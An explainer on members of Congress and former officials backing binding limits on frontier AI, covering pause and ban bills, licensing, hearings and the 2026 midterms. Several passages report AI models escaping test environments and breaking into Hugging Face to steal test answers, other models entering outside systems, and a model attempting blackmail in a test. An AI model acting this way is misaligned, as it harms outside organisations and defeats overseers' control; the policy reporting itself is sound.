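# Legislators and former officials who back binding limits on frontier AI

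## What is a binding limit on frontier AI, and what can a legislator do to get one?

Since 2023, a growing number of politicians have called for laws that could slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. They include members of the US Congress and of parliaments in Britain and elsewhere. Some retired military officers, security officials and former heads of state have joined them. Some supporters want companies to publish safety plans and let outsiders test their models, while others want to prohibit AI that surpasses humans in all areas. Support grew quickly from the middle of 2026, but as of early December no US federal law limits the development of frontier AI.

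A limit is binding when a legal rule, backed by penalties or orders, can stop, delay or cap the development or release of a model. AI companies' promises about their own conduct do not count, since a company can drop them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations wrote in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

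### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently those of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Most capable" is too vague for a court, so legislators use something measurable instead, such as revenue. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House of Representatives published in June 2026, would put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year, according to a news report on ArcaMax.

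The other option is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For a large language model, this computation is usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law has one of 10^26. A model with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training data is almost exactly at California's threshold. A threshold determines whom a rule covers but does not itself forbid anything. It also becomes less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation.

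Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Bills and public statements define it differently, which matters when someone proposes to ban building it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. Part of this is already happening. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Legislators worry that progress could speed up greatly inside a company before anyone outside knows.

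### Seven measures in order of strength

| Measure | What the law would forbid | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Keeping safety plans or serious incidents secret | The developer decides what is safe; an agency checks the paperwork |
| Evaluation mandate | Refusing tests by a government body or outside auditor | The tester reports; the developer still decides whether to go ahead |
| Power to block a release | Releasing a model against an agency's order | An agency, model by model |
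| Licensing | Releasing a model, or in the stricter form training one, without approval | An agency, in advance |
| Compute cap | Any training run above a fixed size | The legislature, or an agency that it empowers to set the number |
| Conditional pause | Developing a class of models until stated conditions hold | The legislature writes the conditions; some named body certifies them |
| Ban | Building a defined kind of system at all | The legislature, and only a new law undoes it |

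Disclosure duties and evaluation mandates are binding law, but on their own they cannot stop a model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of the Great American AI Act, gives an example of each. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would add outside audits under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might still be free to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

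Bullock still wants such duties, arguing that stronger intervention may become necessary within a few years and that a government cannot build the expertise for it in days or months. Publishing safety frameworks is also the measure with the widest backing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around it.

A blocking power lets a developer release a model unless the agency stops it, while licensing requires the agency's approval first, so the developer bears the burden of any delay. Senate negotiators were working on a blocking power in September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws. By 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to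 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go further and require full licensing before release.

Requiring a licence before training is stricter still, because a rule about release doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Licensing has had support from within the industry as well as from its critics, and CSIS notes that OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models some years ago.

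The US government has already stopped a model without any of this legislation. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, so in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, though an order against one model after its release looks more like a block. Officials had to improvise with powers that Congress never designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process.

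Compute caps, pauses and bans don't require anyone to judge an individual model. A cap is crude because it applies to careful and careless developers alike, but a training run's size is much easier to check than its safety. A conditional pause is a ban in practice if no one can show that its conditions are met, or a short delay if a friendly agency can certify them in a month. A ban requires legislators to define a system before anyone has built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would propose both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Diplomats' version of a ban is the red line, a use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would forbid outright.

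The order is approximate, because an agency that refused every licence would be stricter than a cap set far above the compute developers plan to use for training.

### What a legislator can do

Most of what legislators do about AI in public, including signing statements, has no legal force. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws signed the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which they called recent AI behaviour "a warning shot to us all." Such a statement shows colleagues and voters where the signer stands, and it is easy to sign.

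For a hearing, a congressional committee can compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents, and lying to it is a crime. But the committee cannot order a company to stop training an AI model. Normally only the chair can call a hearing, so members of the minority party depend on the majority to hold one.

Members can also publish a discussion draft, which is bill text or an outline released for comment before formal introduction. Sometimes they release an outline first. On 19 November 2026 the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft of the three members' SAFE AI Act followed about two weeks later. A draft is not binding, and its purpose is to bring out objections while they are still easy to address.

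Introducing a bill gives it a number and a place in the queue. Any member can do it alone, so the number of AI bills is a poor indication of how close any of them is to becoming law. The step from draft to bill can be quick. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July, a pace that the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

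A member whose own bill is stuck can try to amend another bill that has to pass, which in Washington is usually the annual defence bill. The 2026 defence bill included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An amendment has the force of law once the larger bill passes. Voting is the only other act on the list that can change the law, and a vote in one chamber has no legal effect until the rest of the process is complete.

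Former officials, such as retired generals and ex-presidents, can sign statements and give evidence, but they cannot introduce a bill, call a hearing or vote. They can only persuade, using their reputation, old contacts and sometimes knowledge of how governments behave under pressure. In Britain, former ministers and military chiefs who sit in the House of Lords are an exception, because they are also legislators.

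### How a bill becomes law

In Washington, a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which goes to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. The majority's leaders largely control which of the remaining bills reach a vote, and sponsors may have to ask for one. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal writing to congressional leaders in September to request a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems. The House passes bills by simple majority, while the Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes for most legislation. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds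 vote in each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends dies. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the 2026 AI bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

At Westminster, a bill's first reading is a formality. Members debate and vote on its principle at second reading, and a committee then goes through it line by line. The whole House can amend it again at report stage and gives final approval at third reading. The other House repeats these steps, the two Houses settle their differences, and the King gives Royal Assent, which is also a formality. There is no 60-vote rule and no working veto, and the Lords can delay most Commons bills for only about a year. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so a bill with government support usually passes. Bills from members who are not ministers, called private members' bills, compete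 for time on 13 Fridays in a normal session, and opponents can often block one by talking until the time runs out.

### The events of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected companies and software maintainers so they could fix the flaws first. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that this announcement was the reason for supporting the bill with Obernolte.

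On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skill and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law about releases would not have covered it. Two days later House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

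The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day, Fortune (2026) reported, and the count later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked only that Washington back international work on the technical means and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

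The statement asks for tools that Fortune described as a way to slow development if it ever becomes necessary, but it leaves open whether anyone should use them. It doesn't call for a pause or set a threshold or date, so a legislator who cites it in favour of an immediate halt is claiming more than the signers agreed to. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

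The first bill to respond to it would give the government information but no power to stop anything. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the bill, in which Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed that CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research on their own.

In September the warnings became much blunter. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up equity to speak out, wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for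 someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. The House had four working days left before the election and took up no broad AI bill, and many Democrats talked about 2027 instead.

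On 3 November voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 54 Senate seats, and *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an estimate of about 255 of the 435 House seats. From January they can choose the committee chairs and schedule votes. They will still be short of 60 seats in the Senate, and further short of the two thirds needed to override a veto by President Donald Trump. Trump threatened vetoes after the result, but *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also said two years of "vetoing everything" did not appeal.

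## Which members of Congress want a pause or a ban, and which want something weaker?

Democrats will control the schedule in both chambers from January, but they have not agreed on which AI measures to bring up. In September, when dozens of members were calling for urgent action, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. The table groups members by the measures they have publicly backed.

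| Measure | Members who have backed it |
|---|---|
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont); Reps. Greg Casar (D-Texas), Yassamin Ansari (D-Arizona) |
| Pause on the most advanced models | Sen. Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan) |
| Possible ban on recursive self-improvement | Sen. John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) |
| Licensing before release | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-California) |
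| Compulsory tests or audits, or a power to stop a dangerous model | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut); Reps. Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), Jay Obernolte (R-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), Ted Lieu (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) |
| Government tracking of automated AI research | Reps. George Whitesides (D-California), Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) |
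| Cooperation with China on testing, inspections or incident reports | Reps. Ro Khanna (D-California), Tom Suozzi (D-New York), Brian Fitzpatrick (R-Pennsylvania) |

### Members who want a pause or a ban

Sanders and Casar have gone furthest by putting their demand into a bill, which they unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department exists and has issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats, said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Sanders cited the industry's own warnings, arguing that if its leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced.

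On 2 December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a speech on the Senate floor to build support for his bill. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can declare one. A president's declaration unlocks special powers that Congress has written into other laws, but Sanders's had no legal effect. Curi (2026) described a political strategy centred on human survival and a superintelligence ban in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*.

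Sanders admitted in the speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This argument can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as its probability multiplied by its severity outweighs what the country loses by waiting.

Ansari took the same position the day after the midterms, writing on X that a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

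On 6 December, Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, called for a pause. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported that she wanted an immediate halt to the development of the most advanced AI models, the construction of new data centres, and the sale of powerful chips to China. Only the first would directly stop an American company from developing a model. Stopping chip sales would hold back Chinese developers but not American ones, so it can appeal to people who dislike the idea of a pause.

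Turning Slotkin's pause into law would require deciding which models count as the most advanced and what would end the halt. Sanders and Casar's bill has an end condition, but Slotkin's written statements about her plan don't give one. The next day, in *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) published the plan as a ten-minute video, with a short text that asks for "real guardrails" and doesn't mention a pause. In a separate note, Slotkin (2026) called a new joint committee of both chambers "the first step". Congress would need weeks or months to set one up, so the pause will not be immediate if the committee comes first.

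### Halting data centres

A Sanders bill would stop the construction of new data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, but would not pause AI itself. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June. The halt would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, according to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill had nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

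Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres, so the bill would slow frontier AI only gradually. Its supporters also have different motives. Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it partly as a way to stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote in July that a data centre moratorium might become necessary, but his concerns were power bills, the grid, air and water (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). A member who shares Pallone's reasons for halting construction may have no objection to more powerful models.

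### Hickenlooper and recursive self-improvement

Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the Senate should "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", so that AI systems do not advance on their own beyond human control. He was writing to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November about the race for majority leader, and said the next leader should have a plan for AI regulation from the first day. He also wanted outside evaluation of models, protection against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable.

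"Consider" is a cautious word, and Hickenlooper had been just as tentative three days earlier, when he told an audience of business people, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited" (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). In the same interview he said it was good that the labs were pushing as fast as they could, and that he wanted American frontier AI to be the best in the world. He compared the rules he had in mind to those for nuclear weapons and for aircraft, which need approval before they go into service.

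Hickenlooper's idea is narrower than a pause because companies could keep building larger models as long as people did the research. In one respect it might still be stricter than a licence for releases, since it would apply to companies' internal work. It would be hard to decide how much AI help to allow. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would stop work that is now routine. The word "unlimited" suggests that Hickenlooper would allow some of it, but he has not said how much.

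### Members who want tests and a power to stop models

Schiff's position became stricter during the autumn. On 13 September he called for a law to put "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company and make sure companies pace new developments safely (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He did not ask for a pause or a ban. He wanted the industry to keep growing, and he warned against ceding ground to China, entrenching monopolies or bypassing state laws. By early December he had moved to full licensing with the MONITOR Act, which could delay a particular model for a long time but would not impose a general halt.

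The FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan introduced with Obernolte in July relied on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On 16 September, she and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Her revised bill goes further than the July version by including a blocking power, as does the SAFE AI Act draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy.

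Some members have proposed limits weaker than a pause or a ban. Lieu and Moran have a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person can shut them down, Solender reported. Hawley and Blumenthal have a bill on assessing and monitoring AI systems.

All of these members accept that companies will keep developing frontier AI, and they want someone to be able to intervene when a model looks dangerous. Whether that is enough depends on how well the tests work and how early they happen. A power to block models only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

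Other members have asked for something weaker than a pause or a ban. Roll Call reported that Khanna called on 23 September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The next day, Suozzi and Fitzpatrick, who lead the centrist Problem Solvers Caucus, and the caucus's AI working group sent a letter urging President Donald Trump to coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). Such an agreement could limit companies if governments enforced it, but the letter does not bind them.

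### Republicans

The pause and ban supporters named above all caucus with the Democrats. Republicans have backed tests, audits and kill switches, usually in bipartisan pairs. Moran, the Texan behind the kill switch bill, wrote in September that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking, according to Solender. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida sounded more alarmed and asked for a special session of Congress to debate AI, but that request doesn't commit her to any particular law.

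Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, argued that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He was objecting to who would write the rules, so his comments don't show whether he would support strict ones.

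### The AI safety caucus and the case against a pause

On 19 November, Representatives Whitesides, Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot amend bills or compel witnesses to appear. According to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), the caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills, develop new ones, and bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members after serious AI incidents. It also lets members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI get involved in the subject. The founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and three cases in which Anthropic's models had left their test environments and got into outside organisations' systems.

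The caucus has 26 founding members besides its three chairs. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) wrote that seven of the 26 are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. Casar and Ansari joined, as did Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Jacobs and Maloy. Some members want a ban and others want audits, so membership is evidence of little beyond concern about AI safety.

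Whitesides used the launch to argue against a ban. He said people in Washington too often present a false choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether". He wants "smart, targeted solutions" that reduce the most serious risks and leave room for innovation. Moran agreed that Congress does not have to choose between innovation and safety.

Whitesides's argument doesn't answer Sanders and Casar, who propose pausing only advanced systems, not banning AI altogether. To answer them, he would need to show that targeted rules can control the most advanced systems while companies keep improving them. Sanders thinks they can't, because the companies admit they don't know how to control these systems. Neither the caucus launch nor Sanders's speech settles whether targeted rules would be enough.

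The objection about China is more serious, because an American pause would bind only American companies. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Schiff and Hickenlooper worry about losing the lead, which helps explain why they want controls on models rather than a general halt.

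A few Democrats doubt that the danger is as great as the warnings suggest. In September, a senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to the Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. The lawmaker still favoured a special committee on AI, partly because staff on other committees would then not have to learn the subject.

### Pledges in the 2026 midterms

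Before the election, the group Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to a letter reported on 7 October in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The letter does not show that any candidate agreed, and a promise to support safety regulations could mean anything from a disclosure requirement to a ban.

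Some candidates went further on their own. By 10 September, Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, had backed a pause in development (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Progressives also wanted the ban to become an issue for possible presidential contenders. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026).

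The midterm results are weak evidence of support for a halt. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. It also cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But larger shares named issues such as corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks consider AI's effect on the congressional races unclear.

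Giella reported that voters passed 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centres. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that these votes were really about AI and that the public wants a pause. Some voters surely do, but Tom's Hardware attributed the backlash to worries about electricity prices, noise and other local effects as well as AI in general, and the results of votes on data centres can't show which of these concerns motivated voters.

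### How press coverage merges the groups

Fortune's coverage of Sanders's emergency speech made support for a halt look larger than it is. The headline called the speech "a preview of what Democrats plan for 2027", and the summary said Sanders would have "a Senate majority behind him" when he tried again in January. He will belong to that majority, but it may not support his bill. Schiff wants licences, and Hickenlooper wants American labs to stay ahead, as Gioino, who wrote the Sanders article, had reported two weeks earlier.

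## What has Congress been told in hearings about pausing or licensing AI?

OpenAI once proposed the licensing that Schiff now wants. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 he told another Senate panel that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. The table lists the main hearings at which someone raised a hard limit or argued against one.

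| Date | Committee | Witnesses | Strongest limit discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Licences for the most capable models |
| 25 July 2023 | Same | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Compulsory tests before release; forced recalls |
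| 12 September 2023 | Same | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Licences, under the senators' own outline |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Altman, Smith, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) | Approval before release, which Altman opposed |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Thomas Mahnken (a defence think tank) | No release until a model is known to be safe |
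| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security), Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | More than voluntary testing |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) | Less computing power for automating AI research |

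### The 2023 hearings and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At the first hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Marcus suggested a safety review like the one for new drugs. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

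Marcus had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, so the senators also discussed a pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which suggests that the pause would have changed little for his company. Blumenthal objected that the rest of the world would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker pointed out that nobody had the power to enforce a moratorium.

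In July, Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and recalls of systems that break the rules. This was three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help far more people carry out biological attacks, and said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, which in practice is close to licensing. Bengio asked governments to restrict access to the most powerful systems and pay for research on defences.

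That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework under which an independent body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. Smith endorsed the idea at a hearing four days later. The earlier hearings probably shaped the framework, since the two senators had run them and its first proposal was the same as the one in Altman's answer. The senators never turned the outline into a bill.

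In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models but left out the licensing agency. The hearings are harder to credit for this bill, because two years had passed and its sponsors had dropped the idea the witnesses were best known for. A year later Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At best, the hearings led to an outline within four months and a weaker bill after more than two years, but no law has resulted.

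### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" while Blumenthal and Hawley questioned witnesses in public. At the first, in September 2023, senators heard from Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives, and from union leaders and critics of the industry. The eighth, in December, was partly about doomsday scenarios. The forums were not hearings, so nobody testified under oath and the Senate released no full record.

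Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the forums to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the secrecy helped defeat AI legislation because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. The forums led to a 2024 report that emphasised new funding and had little on guardrails. Bills on deceptive election ads, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

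The Judiciary hearings were open, got a great deal of press coverage and included a specific licensing proposal, but they didn't produce a law either, so secrecy can't be the main explanation. The stronger complaint is that secrecy weakens accountability. Anyone can look up what Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee about licensing, but there is no comparable public record of what executives told senators in the forums.

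Supporters of a ban have also used private meetings. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders would bring senators from both parties together on 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Senators may ask more basic questions in private, but voters can't see who was persuaded.

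### How OpenAI's position changed

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted light regulation. Altman said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. He still accepted some regulation, as long as it did not slow companies down.

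Altman repeated the message a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that he was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approval of models and to fund testing by the Commerce Department. Under that plan, the government would learn more about dangerous models but couldn't keep them off the market.

Several reasons for the change are plausible. By 2025, Republicans who opposed regulation controlled Congress, and Chinese companies had become more serious competitors. A licensing law was also much less hypothetical for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Testimony alone can't show which reason mattered most, but it does show that a legislator who cites the 2023 proposal as evidence of industry support for licensing is relying on a position Altman has abandoned.

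ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives again called for regulation in September 2026, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to regulate. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar", which could equally mean a licence or more tests.

### The House China committee in June 2025

The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party is an unlikely place to debate restraining American companies. Its June 2025 hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and members of both parties insisted that the U.S. must lead, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

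Even so, several members talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, who called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of it. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

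Another Republican, Neal Dunn of Florida, asked about an Anthropic test in which its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark, the company's head of policy, replied that safety testing might reduce such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He didn't say who would have to know that a system is safe, or how they would know, which is the hardest part of his own rule. Because no accepted test can show that a model is aligned, the act would work as a ban if regulators demanded proof and would change very little if they accepted a company's word.

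The committee's leaders, Krishnamoorthi and Chairman John Moolenaar, acted faster on China, introducing a bill that same week to stop the US government from using Chinese AI models.

### Hearings before and after the Hugging Face break-in

Members were already worried in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Many of them expressed concern about such disclosures at a House session, according to an account in Newsday. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to set common-sense guardrails. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

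The House Homeland Security subcommittee held its hearing on 4 June, days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government access to frontier models. Democrats called the voluntary approach dangerously insufficient, according to an account on Legis1. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two witnesses from the AI industry's side, Joyce of Google and Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies. Afterwards, the Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a summary with a headline about the need for American leadership in developing and deploying frontier models.

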